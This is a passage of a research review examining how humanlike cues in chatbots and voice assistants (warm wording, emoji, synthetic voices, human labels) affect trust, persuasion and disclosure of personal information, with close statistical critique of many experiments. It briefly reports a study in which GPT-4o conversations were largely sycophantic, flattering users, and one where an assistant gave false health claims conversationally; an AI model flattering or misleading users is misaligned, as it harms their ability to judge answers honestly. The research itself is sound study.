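Participants felt a much stronger personal connection to Kai than to InfoBot, by 0.54 points on a five-point scale (*d* of about 0.5), but they did not trust it more. Among those who had first read an article about AI's risks, trust was 0.15 points lower for Kai (interval −0.37 to 0.07, *p* = .19), and the difference was similar among those who had read about the benefits. Combining both halves of the sample gives a difference of about −0.17 (interval roughly −0.32 to −0.02), which would not be statistically significant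 after the correction for several outcomes. This is weak evidence that the friendly version reduced trust, and better evidence that it did not raise trust by much.

Yet Silva Luna and colleagues also estimate, using mediation analysis, that Kai indirectly raised trust by 0.261 points (interval 0.180 to 0.357) by increasing social presence, the sense of dealing with a responsive being. Since the total effect is slightly negative, the direct effect must be around −0.4. They interpret this as two opposing influences, because people can feel connected to a chatbot and still answer cautiously about whether it is safe or useful. That is plausible, since a chatty tone could make a science chatbot seem less serious.

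The invented example shows the same pattern. Participants who were more favourable towards AI before the experiment, knew more about it and used it more often reported both more connection to the chatbot and more trust. Such background differences can make connection and trust correlate even if neither affects the other. Even if the chatbot's features did raise trust indirectly, that would be of limited use to a designer who wants trust if the same features also cancelled the gain.

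The study's method weakens the null result for trust. The trust questions were about AI systems that provide scientific information, whereas the questions on connection were about the chatbot itself. A few minutes with Kai could change someone's opinion of Kai without changing their opinion of AI systems in general.

Silva Luna and colleagues preregistered a plan to exclude anyone who gave identical answers throughout more than one block of questions, but this would have removed about three-quarters of each sample. They relaxed the rule to five or more blocks before analysing any data, which was reasonable. However, so many identical answers suggest that many participants were not reading closely, which would make a small effect harder to detect.

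The difference between reading a chat and using a chatbot may also explain some of the more positive findings elsewhere. Fanny Lalot and Anna-Marie Bertram studied reactions to imagined text chats. *Conversing with chatbots what influences trust* (Kern, 2025) reports that people in their study saw a personalised chatbot as more human and were more willing to use it. In the German live chat, however, intention to use was almost the same for Kai and InfoBot.

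### When a conversational style made false claims more believable

The clearest contrary evidence is a preregistered experiment with 477 people, *Chat but Verify* (Liao and Sundar, 2026). Participants used an AI assistant that gave false information in either a more or a less conversational style. The more conversational version earned more trust. According to *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026), participants believed they were helping to test a new health assistant, and each chose one question from a list. One of the false claims was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy in treating cancer.

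Liao and Sundar explain the effect with a "negative machine heuristic", the belief that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions. A conversational style made this belief less active, and trust rose. This explanation is again a mediation claim, but the study measured the effect of style on trust by comparing randomly assigned groups, so that result doesn't depend on the explanation being right.

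They also tested a remedy, which was to warn people or have them check the answer. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button to check the answer, some could choose to click it, and some had no such option. The icon alone did not reduce trust. Trust fell only among people who clicked, and when clicking was optional, nearly half clicked. Initial doubt cannot explain a fall among people who had to click, though those who chose to may have been more doubtful to begin with.

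This experiment is more relevant than the trust game to the main risk argument, which concerns the danger that people believe wrong answers. The effect may be modest. With about 240 people per style, an observed *d* above roughly 0.18 is significant, and chance may have inflated a smaller true effect. Every participant received false information, so the experiment also cannot show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling true answers from false ones or more positive about all answers.

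This result may differ from the others for several reasons. Sundar told McVerry that a conversational answer seems tailored to the user's question. If so, the conversational answers may have seemed more relevant, besides having more humanlike cues, and relevance is a sensible reason to find an answer credible. Participants also asked only one question, so they saw little of the assistant's performance, whereas participants in the German experiment could ask as many as they liked.

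The studies also measured different things. Liao and Sundar asked about the credibility of a chatbot that had just made a specific claim. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues measured how much money people sent to an AI, and Silva Luna and colleagues asked about AI systems in general. A conversational style could make a particular answer more believable without changing either of the other two measures. A good test would use Liao and Sundar's procedure with an equal number of true and false answers, keep the facts identical in both styles, and pay participants for correctly judging which answers are true.

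### Emotive wording

Emotive wording, which includes emoji, interjections, sympathetic phrases and statements of feeling, can change how human a chatbot seems far more than the cues in the ten-country study did. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) reports an experiment that varied emotional expression separately from non-verbal expression, with about 30 people per version. For a chatbot without non-verbal expression, adding strong emotional expression raised the average humanness rating from 1.98 to 3.64, a *d* of about 1.5 (interval roughly 0.9 to 2.0).

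That experiment measured people's empathy for the chatbot, which also rose, but not their trust in it. Adding a trust measure would be an efficient way to test the causal chain. If each standard deviation of perceived humanness raised trust by 0.3 standard deviations, a manipulation this strong would raise trust by 0.45, and about 80 people per group would be enough to detect the effect. Even if the effect on humanness were half as large, about 310 per group would be enough.

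Two other experiments measured trust. In one of them, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), warm wording changed emotional trust by 0.03 points on a seven-point scale (*p* = .891). The standard error was 0.22, giving a 95% confidence interval of about −0.40 to 0.46, so the experiment could have missed a practically important increase or decrease in trust.

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, found that trust depended mainly on the chatbot's competence (*d* up to 0.72) and less on its warmth. Showing an understanding of the user's perspective (cognitive empathy) also raised trust, but expressing a shared feeling (affective empathy) did not.

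For the bank customer whose card has stopped working, "You need the card before your trip on Friday" shows that the chatbot has identified the problem, while "Oh no, that must be stressful" mostly expresses a feeling. If Kadambi and colleagues are right, the first reply should increase trust more. That would be reasonable, because a chatbot that has identified the problem is more likely to solve it. This kind of cue is also the hardest to separate from the content of the reply.

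### Which cues researchers have tested alone

Krämer, Lamia and colleagues (2025), in *Tricking into Trusting*, separately tested two cues that ChatGPT displays, its typing behaviour and its habit of addressing the user personally. They measured trust as perceived benevolence, ability and integrity. Among 617 people, the only significant effect of either cue on trust was that typing behaviour increased perceived benevolence. With two cues and three measures, the chance of at least one false positive is about 26% if the tests are independent, so the finding needs replication. If it is real, it fits the pattern in the other experiments, where humanlike cues make a chatbot seem nicer but no more capable. Krämer, Kühn and Horstmann (2025), in *My AI is not My (Virtual) Friend*, also report that humanlike design cues in a chatbot did not increase trust.

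The table lists the cues in text chatbots that these larger experiments varied one at a time.

| Cue | Study | People | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human name | Reani and colleagues | 1,256 | No significant effect |
| Human photo | Reani and colleagues | 1,256 | No significant effect |
| Friendly style with small talk and pauses | Reani and colleagues | 1,256 | No significant effect |
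| Typing behaviour | Krämer and colleagues | 617 | Higher for benevolence only |
| Personal address | Krämer and colleagues | 617 | No significant effect |

The friendly style combines tone, small talk and timing. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Olanubi and colleagues, 2024) was a larger test of first-person wording, but it also varied whether the system spoke aloud, so it belongs with the evidence on voice. No preregistered experiment with several hundred people appears to have varied emoji, apologies, interjections, sympathetic phrases or statements of feeling one at a time in a text chatbot and measured trust. A company that removes emoji from its chatbot to prevent misplaced trust, or adds them to win trust, is therefore guessing at the effect.

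Some of these cues would be easier to isolate than others. Researchers could add or remove an emoji after a complete sentence without changing much else, because the emoji adds little information. An apology usually follows a mistake, and users may take it as a sign that the system has recognised the error. A study of apologies would therefore need a plain version that acknowledges the same mistake without apologising.

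The larger obstacle is sample size. If a single cue raises perceived humanness by 0.13 standard deviations, as the photo did, and each standard deviation of humanness raises trust by 0.3, the cue raises trust by about 0.04 standard deviations. Detecting that reliably takes nearly 10,000 people per group. Researchers could test five cues in one experiment by switching emoji, apologies, interjections, sympathy and statements of feeling on or off independently for each participant. Every person would then count towards every comparison, so about 20,000 people would be enough to test all five.

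## Voice and trust

Voice had only a small average effect on self-reported trust in the pooled studies, but those studies covered a range of systems, from robots to voice assistants.

### What a voice adds

If the bank's chatbot read its reply aloud, the customer would hear the same information about the card, but at a pace they don't control and with intonation that stresses some words. The voice would also suggest a sex, an age and perhaps a region. *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that filled pauses, speaking rate and pitch affect how confident a speaker seems.

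Comparing speech with text changes several things at once. People who trust a spoken answer more may feel that they are dealing with someone, may have understood the answer better, or may simply like that voice. An experiment from 2000, cited by Cohn and colleagues, shows that speech can matter for reasons other than making a machine seem human. Pairs of people cooperated better when a computer voice spoke their messages than when they used text chat, although both partners were human in each case.

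### A large test of speech

Cohn and colleagues published the main large experiment on voice in 2024, with 2,165 US adults. Each participant clicked a button to ask 20 pre-written questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking, such as what the symptoms of a stroke are, and received pre-written answers. Half of the participants read the answers, and the other half read them while a synthetic female voice spoke them. Independently of the voice condition, the system introduced each answer with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

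After each answer, participants rated its accuracy and how risky an error would be, and said whether they would check it elsewhere. At the end, they rated the system's overall trustworthiness and its humanness. Cohn and colleagues scored humanness out of 25 by adding up five items.

The voice raised the humanness score by about 0.72 points. The test statistic implies an effect size (*d*) of about 0.17, with an interval from roughly 0.08 to 0.25. Adding speech therefore increased perceived humanness about as much as the friendly style did in the financial-advice study.

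The voice also raised accuracy ratings. Under the published model, a typical participant had about a 38% chance of calling an answer "completely accurate" with the voice and 33% without it. The odds of a higher rating were about 1.22 times as high with the voice, which corresponds to a *d* of roughly 0.1.

This result looks far more certain in the paper than it is. The published standard error for the voice coefficient is 0.0042. But participants differed widely in how generously they rated accuracy, with a variance of 2.44 in the model, and each of them belonged to only one group. With 2,165 people, the standard error can hardly be smaller than

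√(2.44 / 2,165) ≈ 0.034

which is eight times the published figure. The same formula closely reproduces the published errors for the other two ratings (0.03 and 0.04), so the accuracy figure is probably a computing fault. With the larger error, the effect is still significant (*p* of about .004), but the interval for the odds ratio runs from around 1.07 to 1.40.

The voice had no significant effect on the other ratings. The null result for risk is weak evidence about trust, because participants rated how bad an error *would* be, and someone can completely trust an answer about medication and still think a mistake would be dangerous. Willingness to check is a more useful measure, since checking protects people if an answer is wrong. Participants who heard the voice were about as willing to check as those who didn't (odds ratio 0.94, interval roughly 0.8 to 1.1).

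Overall trustworthiness didn't change either, although people who rated the system as more human also rated it as much more trustworthy. If that correlation were entirely causal, the extra 0.72 points of humanness would have raised trustworthiness by a *d* of around 0.1. The experiment had only slightly more than a 50% chance of detecting an effect that small, so we can't conclude from it whether humanness increases trust.

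The accuracy result also does not show that a voice makes people believe false information, because every answer in Cohn and colleagues' experiment was accurate, to the best of their knowledge. Participants who heard the voice therefore gave ratings slightly closer to the truth. Liao and Sundar's study had the reverse problem, because all of its answers were false. Cohn and colleagues' participants also asked questions that someone else had chosen, and they had no reason to act on the answers. Cohn and colleagues do not mention a preregistration.

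### "I" and "the system"

Saying "I" instead of "the system" had no effect on perceived humanness, overall trustworthiness or average ratings of accuracy and risk. It changed accuracy and risk ratings for only two of the five topics. With "I", participants rated answers about medication as more accurate and less risky, and answers about careers as less accurate and more risky. In each case the chance of a "completely accurate" rating changed by about two percentage points.

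The abstract mentions only the favourable topic, and the paper recommends that designers consider alternatives to "I". One topic out of five is weak support for that recommendation. The standard errors for the accuracy results are again implausibly small, and the risk results are borderline after a correction for testing several topics and ratings. Cohn and colleagues suggest that "I" might make the system sound like an expert on medication but more subjective about careers. They call the first part speculative, and the experiment tests neither part.

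The experiment was also a weak test of the word "I", which appeared once per answer, in an opening phrase that participants saw 20 times and may have stopped reading. An ordinary chatbot uses phrases such as "I think", "I'm sorry" and "I'd suggest" throughout a conversation, which might have a larger effect.

### Four generations

In *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2026) reanalysed answers from 1,485 of the 2024 participants, balanced across generations, to compare how four generations responded. (An earlier abstract, *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, gives the number as 1,530.) Because the 2026 paper reuses the 2024 data, its agreement with the 2024 paper is not evidence that the results would replicate.

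The re-analysis does give more believable margins of error. The voice multiplied the odds of a higher accuracy rating by about 1.25 (interval 1.04 to 1.49) and raised humanness by about 0.54 points, a *d* of roughly 0.13. It again had no effect on risk or checking. The paper reports no effect of "I" on accuracy for any topic, and it did not test whether the effect of "I" on risk varied by topic.

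The voice had about the same effect in every generation, but ratings differed more between generations than between the voice and text groups. Gen Z, aged 18 to 26, rated the system 1.14 points below average for humanness, and rated it as less trustworthy and its answers as less accurate. Baby boomers, aged 58 to 77, found the system more humanlike than average but its answers less accurate. If seeming human were a main cause of trust in what a system says, we would expect ratings of humanness and accuracy to rise and fall together, but generations differ in so many ways that another difference could easily have cancelled the effect.

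### The Kansas study of voice assistants

University of Kansas researchers surveyed 277 users of voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa. People who find an assistant's voice friendly or its appearance attractive tend to trust it and forget about the security risk, according to KU News' *Humanlike design of AI voice assistants helps users disregard security risks*. The researchers analysed the answers with structural equation modelling, which fits an assumed network of causes to the correlations between those answers.

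Users in the study rated how humanlike their own assistant was, how much they enjoyed it and how risky it seemed. The study did not randomly assign voices. Users who rated their assistant as more humanlike tended to enjoy it more, and those who enjoyed it more tended to see less risk and have less intention to stop using it. The study found no direct link between humanlike qualities and perceived risk.

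These correlations have the same weakness as those in the mediation analyses of text chatbots. For example, people who worry about being recorded may enjoy their assistant less because of that worry. A structural equation model cannot rule this out, because the researcher decides in advance the direction of each effect. The sample also consisted only of users, so it excluded people who avoided voice assistants because of security concerns.

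Even if enjoyment does lower perceived risk, "disregard" overstates the finding, because a user who reports little risk may have thought about it and reached a sensible conclusion. To show that a voice makes people disregard a risk, researchers would have to assign the voice at random, create a real security problem and record who overlooked it. The survey supports only the narrower claim that people who enjoy their assistant more also see it as less risky.

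### Spoken language models and behaviour

Two experiments from late 2026 measured what people did, or whether they changed their minds, after listening to an AI. Neither methods section mentions a preregistration.

In the experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, 81 people in Germany read short descriptions of a patient's symptoms and picked one of three diagnoses. They then heard a recommendation, which agreed with their choice in half the cases, and chose again. The recommendations were scripted, with identical wording in two voices. One voice was expressive, with audible breaths and the German equivalent of "um", and the other was flat, low and slightly slow. Each participant heard both, in separate blocks.

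When the AI disagreed with them, participants changed their diagnosis 45.7% of the time, and the choice of voice had no detectable effect on this rate. They rated the expressive voice as more humanlike, warmer and more trustworthy than the other voice, but equally competent. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues conclude that what the system says matters, rather than how human it sounds.

That conclusion is too firm for a study of 81 people. The AI disagreed with participants only 162 times in each voice, so the difference between the voices has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The model's estimate is a few points in favour of the expressive voice. The experiment could easily have missed an effect large enough to matter to a health service, such as a humanlike voice persuading an extra 8 patients in every 100 to drop their own diagnosis. The evidence on confidence is more precise.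 Agreement from the AI raised confidence by about one point more than disagreement did on a seven-point scale, and this gap differed between the voices by only 0.05 points (interval −0.33 to 0.24).

The other experiment was larger, but it had no comparison that isolated the effect of voice. For *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) recruited 616 people in Britain. Most talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough, while a control group recorded their own views. The researchers told some versions of the model to hold a position but never to persuade anyone.

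| Model's position | Change on an 11-point scale, compared with control |
|---|---|
| Not far enough | 0.96 towards "not far enough" |
| Too far | 0.38 towards "too far" |
| None given | 0.37 towards "not far enough" |

Participants' stated opinions did change after a single conversation, but everyone who talked to the model did so by voice. The same arguments in text might have worked just as well. Frantzi and colleagues describe the evidence comparing voice with text as sparse. AI can persuade people without a voice, as it did in the four preregistered experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which used only typed conversations.

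People whose conversations were sycophantic, meaning that the model flattered them or avoided challenging them, found the model more persuasive but did not change their opinions more. This finding is tentative, because about ten in eleven conversations were sycophantic and sycophancy was not randomly assigned. If it holds up, ratings of how persuasive a spoken system is will be a poor measure of how much it changes people's opinions.

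No preregistered experiment appears to have compared how much people adopt the same advice from a language model when they hear it and when they read it. A four-week trial assigned people to voice or text, but it mainly studied outcomes such as loneliness, which depend on repeated use.

### Human and synthetic voices

Much of the older research compared a recorded human voice with a synthetic one. A survey of the field cited by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues found that people generally prefer humanlike voices and often trust them more, but that the evidence on behaviour, such as whether people are persuaded, is inconsistent.

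Some of that preference probably arose because human voices were clearer, not because they were human. Early synthetic speech was hard to follow, and people may reasonably put less trust in advice they struggle to make out. In the diagnosis experiment, participants still found the expressive voice easier to understand than the flat one. Ordinary synthetic speech is now clear, so an effect measured with a robotic voice in 2005 probably overstates what a company gains today by switching from one good synthetic voice to a slightly more human one.

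For the choice between speech and text, the bias could go the other way, because a modern voice might do more for trust even if a crude voice in an early experiment did little. The *d* of about 0.1 for rated accuracy comes from a fairly recent synthetic voice, but that voice only read out fixed answers, whereas current systems can be interrupted and can adjust their tone to the user.

Some listeners still find synthetic voices artificial. In the diagnosis experiment, participants rated even the voice with breaths and hesitations as fairly artificial. When Cohn and colleagues asked whether the system seemed like a real person, those who had heard it speak were more likely to mention robots or machines. One baby boomer wrote that the voice sounded real, but a member of Gen Z complained that it had no tones. Speech gives people more to judge, and some will notice what is missing. A synthetic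 voice can also seem less human right after a real one than it does alone.

The older findings that seem most likely to last are about the kind of person a voice suggests. In a 2018 experiment by Torre and colleagues, participants invested more money with a system that had a standard southern British accent than with one that had a Liverpool or Birmingham accent. All the voices were synthetic, so the difference came from the accent. The difference appeared only when the system was paying good returns, which suggests that a pleasing voice adds to trust in a system that performs well but doesn't make up for poor performance.

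In the studies above, participants knew or could easily tell that they were listening to a machine. Someone who mistakes a synthetic voice on the phone for a bank clerk is responding to a false belief about who is calling. Experiments that change whether the speaker is labelled as a human or a machine are therefore a better guide to that case than experiments that change how the voice sounds.

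## Humanlike cues and the disclosure of personal information

Researchers have proposed that humanlike cues could either increase or reduce disclosure. A friendly face or manner may build rapport, making people more willing to talk about themselves. It may also bring back the fear of being judged, which leads people to hide embarrassing facts. In *It's Only a Computer* (2014), Gratch, Lucas and colleagues quote an older explanation that people are candid with computers because their answers seem to "disappear" into the machine. A face on the screen could weaken that impression.

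The predictions conflict most when the facts are embarrassing. A delivery address gives the bank customer no reason for shame, so only rapport should matter when Alex asks for it. If Alex asked about gambling debts, rapport would encourage the customer to answer and fear of judgement would discourage it. *Different dimensions of anthropomorphic design cues* (Chen, Li and Ham, 2024) summarises a 2015 experiment by Sah and Peng on a health website, where both effects may have occurred. Human pictures made people more self-conscious, which seemed to reduce disclosure, while humanlike wording seemed to increase it.

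### Photographs and friendly wording in web surveys

The largest samples come from survey researchers, who need honest answers from thousands of people about drugs, alcohol and sex. They usually can't check the answers, so they randomly assign people to different versions of a survey and count how many in each group admit to something embarrassing. Because the assignment is random, the groups should have behaved similarly in the past. If one group admits to more, it is probably being more honest, though some people may be boasting.

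In *Social Presence in Web Surveys* (2001), Tourangeau, Couper and Steiger had 3,047 people complete an online questionnaire. At several points, respondents saw a photo of a male researcher, a photo of a female researcher or the study's logo. The photos came with a greeting such as "Hi! My name is Roger Tourangeau." Independently, half of the respondents got first-person wording that used their name and repeated some of their earlier answers, and the other half got impersonal wording.

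Respondents scored one point for each of seven things they admitted, such as having used cocaine, drinking almost every day or not having voted. The average score was 3.27 with the logo, 3.21 with the man's photo and 3.31 with the woman's. It was 3.30 with the friendly wording and 3.27 with the impersonal wording. The standard errors for the photo groups imply a standard deviation of about 1.6, so a photo is unlikely to have changed disclosure by more than about 0.1 standard deviations in either direction.

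This is strong evidence against a large effect of such cues in surveys, but weaker evidence about chatbots, because respondents saw a photo above a questionnaire rather than having a conversation. Only about a fifth of the people invited took part, and those most worried about privacy may have stayed away. Tourangeau and colleagues suspect that earlier laboratory experiments found larger effects because student participants look for clues to what the experimenter wants, whereas survey respondents usually don't know they are in an experiment.

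### Human and synthetic voices on the telephone

In *Humanizing self-administered surveys* (2003), the same team also varied the voice in an automated telephone survey. Using a male or female voice made no difference to disclosure. In *Does Voice Matter?* (2004), Couper, Singer and Tourangeau tested a much stronger contrast with 1,396 people in Michigan. A live interviewer questioned 400 of them, and the others answered an automated system that used a recorded human voice, a fairly natural synthetic voice or a mechanical one.

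| | Live interviewer | Recorded human | Natural synthetic | Mechanical synthetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How human the voice sounded, from 1 to 5 | – | 3.93 | 2.97 | 2.37 |
| Had ever smoked marijuana | 26.1% | 31.2% | 32.0% | 31.9% |
| Drank several times a week or more | 13.5% | 16.4% | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| Had bought or rented pornographic videos in the past year | 4.3% | 7.6% | 7.9% | 9.8% |

People disclosed more to the automated system than to a live interviewer on five of the eleven behaviours in the survey. Disclosure did not differ significantly between the three automated voices on any of the eleven, even though the recorded voice sounded far more human than the mechanical one (*d* of about 1.3). That difference in perceived humanness is several times larger than in most chatbot experiments.

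The result for any single question is less precise. For marijuana, the gap between the recorded and mechanical voices was 0.7 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points. A human voice could therefore have reduced admissions by as much as a live interviewer did. In all three examples, the recorded voice got slightly fewer admissions than the mechanical one, as we would expect if people feared judgement, but the differences could easily be due to chance.

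The gap between live and automated interviews may also be partly due to who stayed on the line. About 24% of the people transferred to the automated system hung up before the end. If they were more secretive than those who stayed, their absence would make the automated system seem better at eliciting candid answers than it was. The three automated voices had similar hang-up rates, so this problem hardly affects the comparison between them.

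Couper and colleagues could check answers to one question against court records, which showed that 514 of the respondents had recently declared bankruptcy. Similar shares admitted this to a live interviewer (74%) and to the automated system (about 76%). But 19% falsely denied it to the interviewer, compared with about 9% to the automated system, where more people skipped the question. The interviewer may therefore have led people to lie when they would otherwise have skipped the question, an effect that counting only admissions would miss.

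A smaller telephone survey of 100 people about sexual behaviour had suggested that the voice does matter. Nass and colleagues (2003) reported that people admitted more to a synthetic voice than to a recorded one if the voice was female, and less if it was male. The test statistic was right at the threshold of significance, with about 20 people per version. The Michigan survey had about ten times as many people in total on its automated lines and showed no such pattern.

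### Animated interviewers

A talking face might affect people more than a still photo. Lind and colleagues (2013) tested this with 235 people in a laboratory in *Why do survey respondents disclose more when computers ask the questions?* Participants answered questions from a human interviewer face to face, a recorded voice alone, or one of two animated interviewers, one with more facial movement than the other. All four versions used the same person's voice.

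On most of the questions Lind and colleagues compared, people disclosed more to the voice alone than to any of the other interviewers. Adding an animated face therefore seemed to remove much of the extra candour people show a computer compared with a human interviewer, which supports the explanation that people hold back because they fear being judged.

However, the comparison was biased towards this result. It covered only the ten questions on which answers to the voice alone and to the human interviewer had already differed, generally with more disclosure to the voice. The voice-only group probably scored high on some of these questions by chance, and it would then tend to score higher than the two animated-interviewer groups even if faces had no effect. With about 59 people per version, chance differences of 0.2 or 0.3 standard deviations are common. A fair test would choose the questions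 in advance or use fresh participants for the second comparison.

Other experiments on faces have had conflicting results. According to the review by Chen and colleagues, Pickard and Roster (2020) also found more disclosure to a system without a face than to one with a humanlike face, but Stock and colleagues (2023) found the most disclosure to the most humanlike chatbot. Differences between people may partly explain this. *Comprehension and engagement in survey interviews with virtual agents* notes that participants in the Lind study had opposite emotional reactions to the same animated interviewer, and that these reactions correlated with their willingness to disclose.

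There is also a little evidence that rapport increases disclosure. In one experiment in *Rapport and Its Impact on the Disclosure of Sensitive Information*, people who had got on well with an interviewer later disclosed more to an automated voice, but the effect was only marginally significant. Whether the voice was the same or different made no significant difference. People who warm to an interviewer may also be more open in general, which could explain the effect.

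### Who people think is listening

The best-known study of virtual interviewers kept the cues the same and changed what people believed about who was in control. Gratch and colleagues recruited 239 people through Craigslist for a health interview with an animated woman on a screen. They told some participants that a computer controlled the woman, and told the others that a colleague in another room could see and hear them and would choose her replies. Regardless of what participants had been told, a person controlled some of the interviews and software ran the rest.

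Participants who believed they were talking to a computer reported less fear of disclosing personal information and less effort to make a good impression. Whether a person or a computer was actually in control made no difference to either measure. Everyone saw the same face and heard the same voice, so this is an effect of the label. It does not show whether removing the face would have made people more candid.

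The label "human" or "computer" also told people whether a stranger was watching them. Someone who holds back when a stranger is watching may be protecting their privacy sensibly, and might hold back just as much from a computer if they knew that staff would read the transcript. The result therefore suggests a less familiar danger: a chatbot that seems unlike a person may make users feel unobserved when the company is storing every word.

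The effect may also be smaller than it appears. Gratch and colleagues analysed only 154 of the 239 participants, and they seem to have excluded most of the others for giving the wrong answer when asked who controlled the interviewer. The comparison therefore leaves out people who were told about a human operator but didn't believe it. The remaining groups are no longer fully random, and the result applies to people who believe what they are told about who controls the interviewer. The paper also used questionnaires to measure fear and impression management, rather than counting what people revealed. USC Today nevertheless reported that people were more honest about their symptoms when they thought no human was observing.

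### Closeness to a partner labelled human or AI

Kleinert and colleagues ran two trials that come closest to a preregistered test of what people reveal to a language model. A total of 492 students in Germany spent about 15 minutes exchanging written answers with a partner. The questions were either small talk or "deep talk", such as what they valued most in a friendship. Real students or PaLM 2, Google's language model, had written the partner's answers beforehand. The model wrote as fictional students with names, ages and fields of study.

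In the first trial, everyone believed their partner was human. After deep talk, people felt closer to the AI than to the real students, by 0.63 points on a nine-point scale (*d* of about 0.35, interval roughly 0.04 to 0.65). After small talk, the difference was not significant. In the second trial, which used only deep talk, telling people their partner was an AI reduced closeness by 0.45 points (*d* of about 0.24).

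The evidence is weak for the word "only" in the paper's title, which says that AI outperforms humans "only when labelled as human". The published averages imply that the AI's lead was about 0.05 points when people thought they were dealing with an AI and 0.63 when they thought they were dealing with a human. The difference between these leads has an interval of about −0.2 to 1.4, so the label may not have changed the AI's lead (*p* = .155).

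The label also had little effect on how personal people's answers were. Kleinert and colleagues used software to measure the share of words about the self, emotions and social life, which was 34.1% under both labels. With 334 people in this comparison, the margin of error is about 0.2 standard deviations. But people wrote about 182 words to a partner labelled AI, to whom they felt less close, and 198 to one labelled human (*d* of about 0.25), so they wrote roughly 8% fewer personal words in total to the partner labelled AI.

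These word counts were exploratory, because the preregistered outcome was closeness. They are also a crude measure of privacy. "I love seeing my friends" scores very high, while "bankrupt twice since 2019" scores close to zero. A study of risk would need to count facts that could harm someone, such as a diagnosis, a debt or an address.

Szczuka, Mühl and colleagues (2026), in *10 Questions to Fall in Love with A Chatbot*, found no significant effect of the label on closeness. Their 307 participants rated ten answers from a dating profile, all written by a language model. This finding is compatible with the German result, because a study with about 150 people per label would miss a reduction in closeness of 0.24 standard deviations almost half the time. Participants also only read the profile, so they could not disclose anything in return.

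### Stated willingness and actual answers

Many chatbot experiments ask people what they *would* disclose. Chen and colleagues at Eindhoven University of Technology showed 248 people from a Chinese online panel a video of someone asking a chatbot for help with insomnia. The chatbot's picture was either a cartoon person or a robot, and its style was either humanlike or mechanical. Participants imagined being the user and rated how willing they would be to share information ranging from their taste in music to the length of their longest relationship.

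The humanlike style raised willingness from 4.26 to 5.22 on a seven-point scale (*d* of about 0.76), one of the largest effects in this literature. The picture had no overall effect. The style raised willingness by 1.31 points with a human picture and by 0.61 with a robot picture. Chen and colleagues take this difference as a sign that people dislike mismatched cues. But changing the picture made no significant difference within either style, so the evidence for that explanation is weak.

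The scripts suggest a simpler reason for the large effect. The humanlike chatbot asked about the user's problem and promised "targeted advice" in return. The mechanical one replied "Please enter a question" and later answered only "Mindfulness meditation". A viewer could reasonably decide that only the first chatbot would make good use of personal information. The two styles also differed greatly in how humanlike they seemed (*d* of about 2.6), and few companies choose between versions that far apart.

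The results look different when researchers count real answers. Schuetzler, Giboney and colleagues (2018), in *The influence of conversational agent embodiment and conversational relevance*, asked 165 American students about their drinking. Some talked to a human interviewer, some filled in an online survey, and the rest used one of four chatbots. Two began with small talk that responded to what the student said. If a student mentioned hiking, for example, the chatbot said it had wanted to try hiking for a while. The other two asked generic follow-up questions. One chatbot of each kind had an animated face. All four then asked about drinking in the same way.

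| | Drinks in a typical week | Days drunk in the past month |
|---|---|---|
| Human interviewer | 3.7 | 1.4 |
| Online survey | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Chatbot with responsive small talk | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Chatbot with generic small talk | 5.9 | 4.2 |

Students reported less drinking to the more responsive chatbots, which is the opposite of what the rapport prediction and the Eindhoven study suggest. The animated face made no significant difference. Schuetzler and colleagues conclude that students answer a more capable chatbot less truthfully because they feel it is judging them.

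I would expect this result to shrink if someone repeated it.

The published *p* values for the two drinking questions appear to be one-sided. With a two-sided test, the difference is significant for days drunk (*p* of about .04) but not for drinks per week (*p* of about .22). In the main statistical model, the effect of responsive small talk was less than a third as large for chatbots with a face as for those without one. Students reported about as many days drunk to the responsive chatbots as in the online survey, so the figure for the generic chatbots may have been unusually high.

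The two studies can't both be a guide to what users reveal, because one measured people's intentions to disclose mostly harmless facts after watching a video, while the other measured their answers about drinking after a conversation. The second kind of measure matters more for assessing privacy risk, although the study that used it was small.

### What 22 participants can establish

*Knowledge cues to human origins facilitate self-disclosure during interactions with chatbots* (Warren-Smith, Laban and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 22 adults each talked to the same scripted chatbot twice, once as "Chatbot D12" and once as "Sam", supposedly a human research assistant. They wrote longer answers to Sam and felt that they had disclosed more. The psychology news site PsyPost covered the study in late 2025 under the headline *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced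 as human* (Dolan, 2025).

Because each person talked to both, the design needs fewer people than one with separate groups, but with 22 people a difference is significant only if it is at least 0.44 standard deviations of the within-person differences. If the true effect of the label on the length of answers is 0.25, as in the German trials, a study of this size would detect it only about 20 to 40% of the time, depending on how consistent the length of each person's answers is. When it did detect the effect, it would usually overestimate it.

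The results were also mixed. Participants wrote more to Sam, but their answers to D12 were more emotional, and they rated D12 as slightly friendlier. Trust did not differ significantly. Dolan describes at least nine outcomes, which gives about a 37% chance of at least one false positive if the tests are independent.

Most participants suspected that both partners were chatbots, and Laban told PsyPost that the introduction alone was therefore enough to change behaviour. That is possible, but participants met both versions in one session and could also have guessed what the researchers hoped to find. The longer answers to Sam are in the same direction as the German results, but the German trials are larger and give a better estimate of the size of the effect. The study of 22 people adds very little to them.

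### When the system discloses first

People often share something personal after someone else has done so. Designers of virtual interviewers have copied this self-disclosure, and Gratch and colleagues list it among the techniques for building rapport, along with nodding and expressions of empathy. People might therefore disclose more to a chatbot that first describes its own worries than to one that only asks questions.

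The German trials offer some support. In deep talk, 38% of the AI's words were about the self, emotions or social life, compared with 32% of the real students' words. Participants who believed their partner was human used slightly more such words with the AI than with the students (34.8% versus 33.3%, *p* = .049). Participants also disclosed more when their partner disclosed more (*r* = 0.18, interval 0.03 to 0.33).

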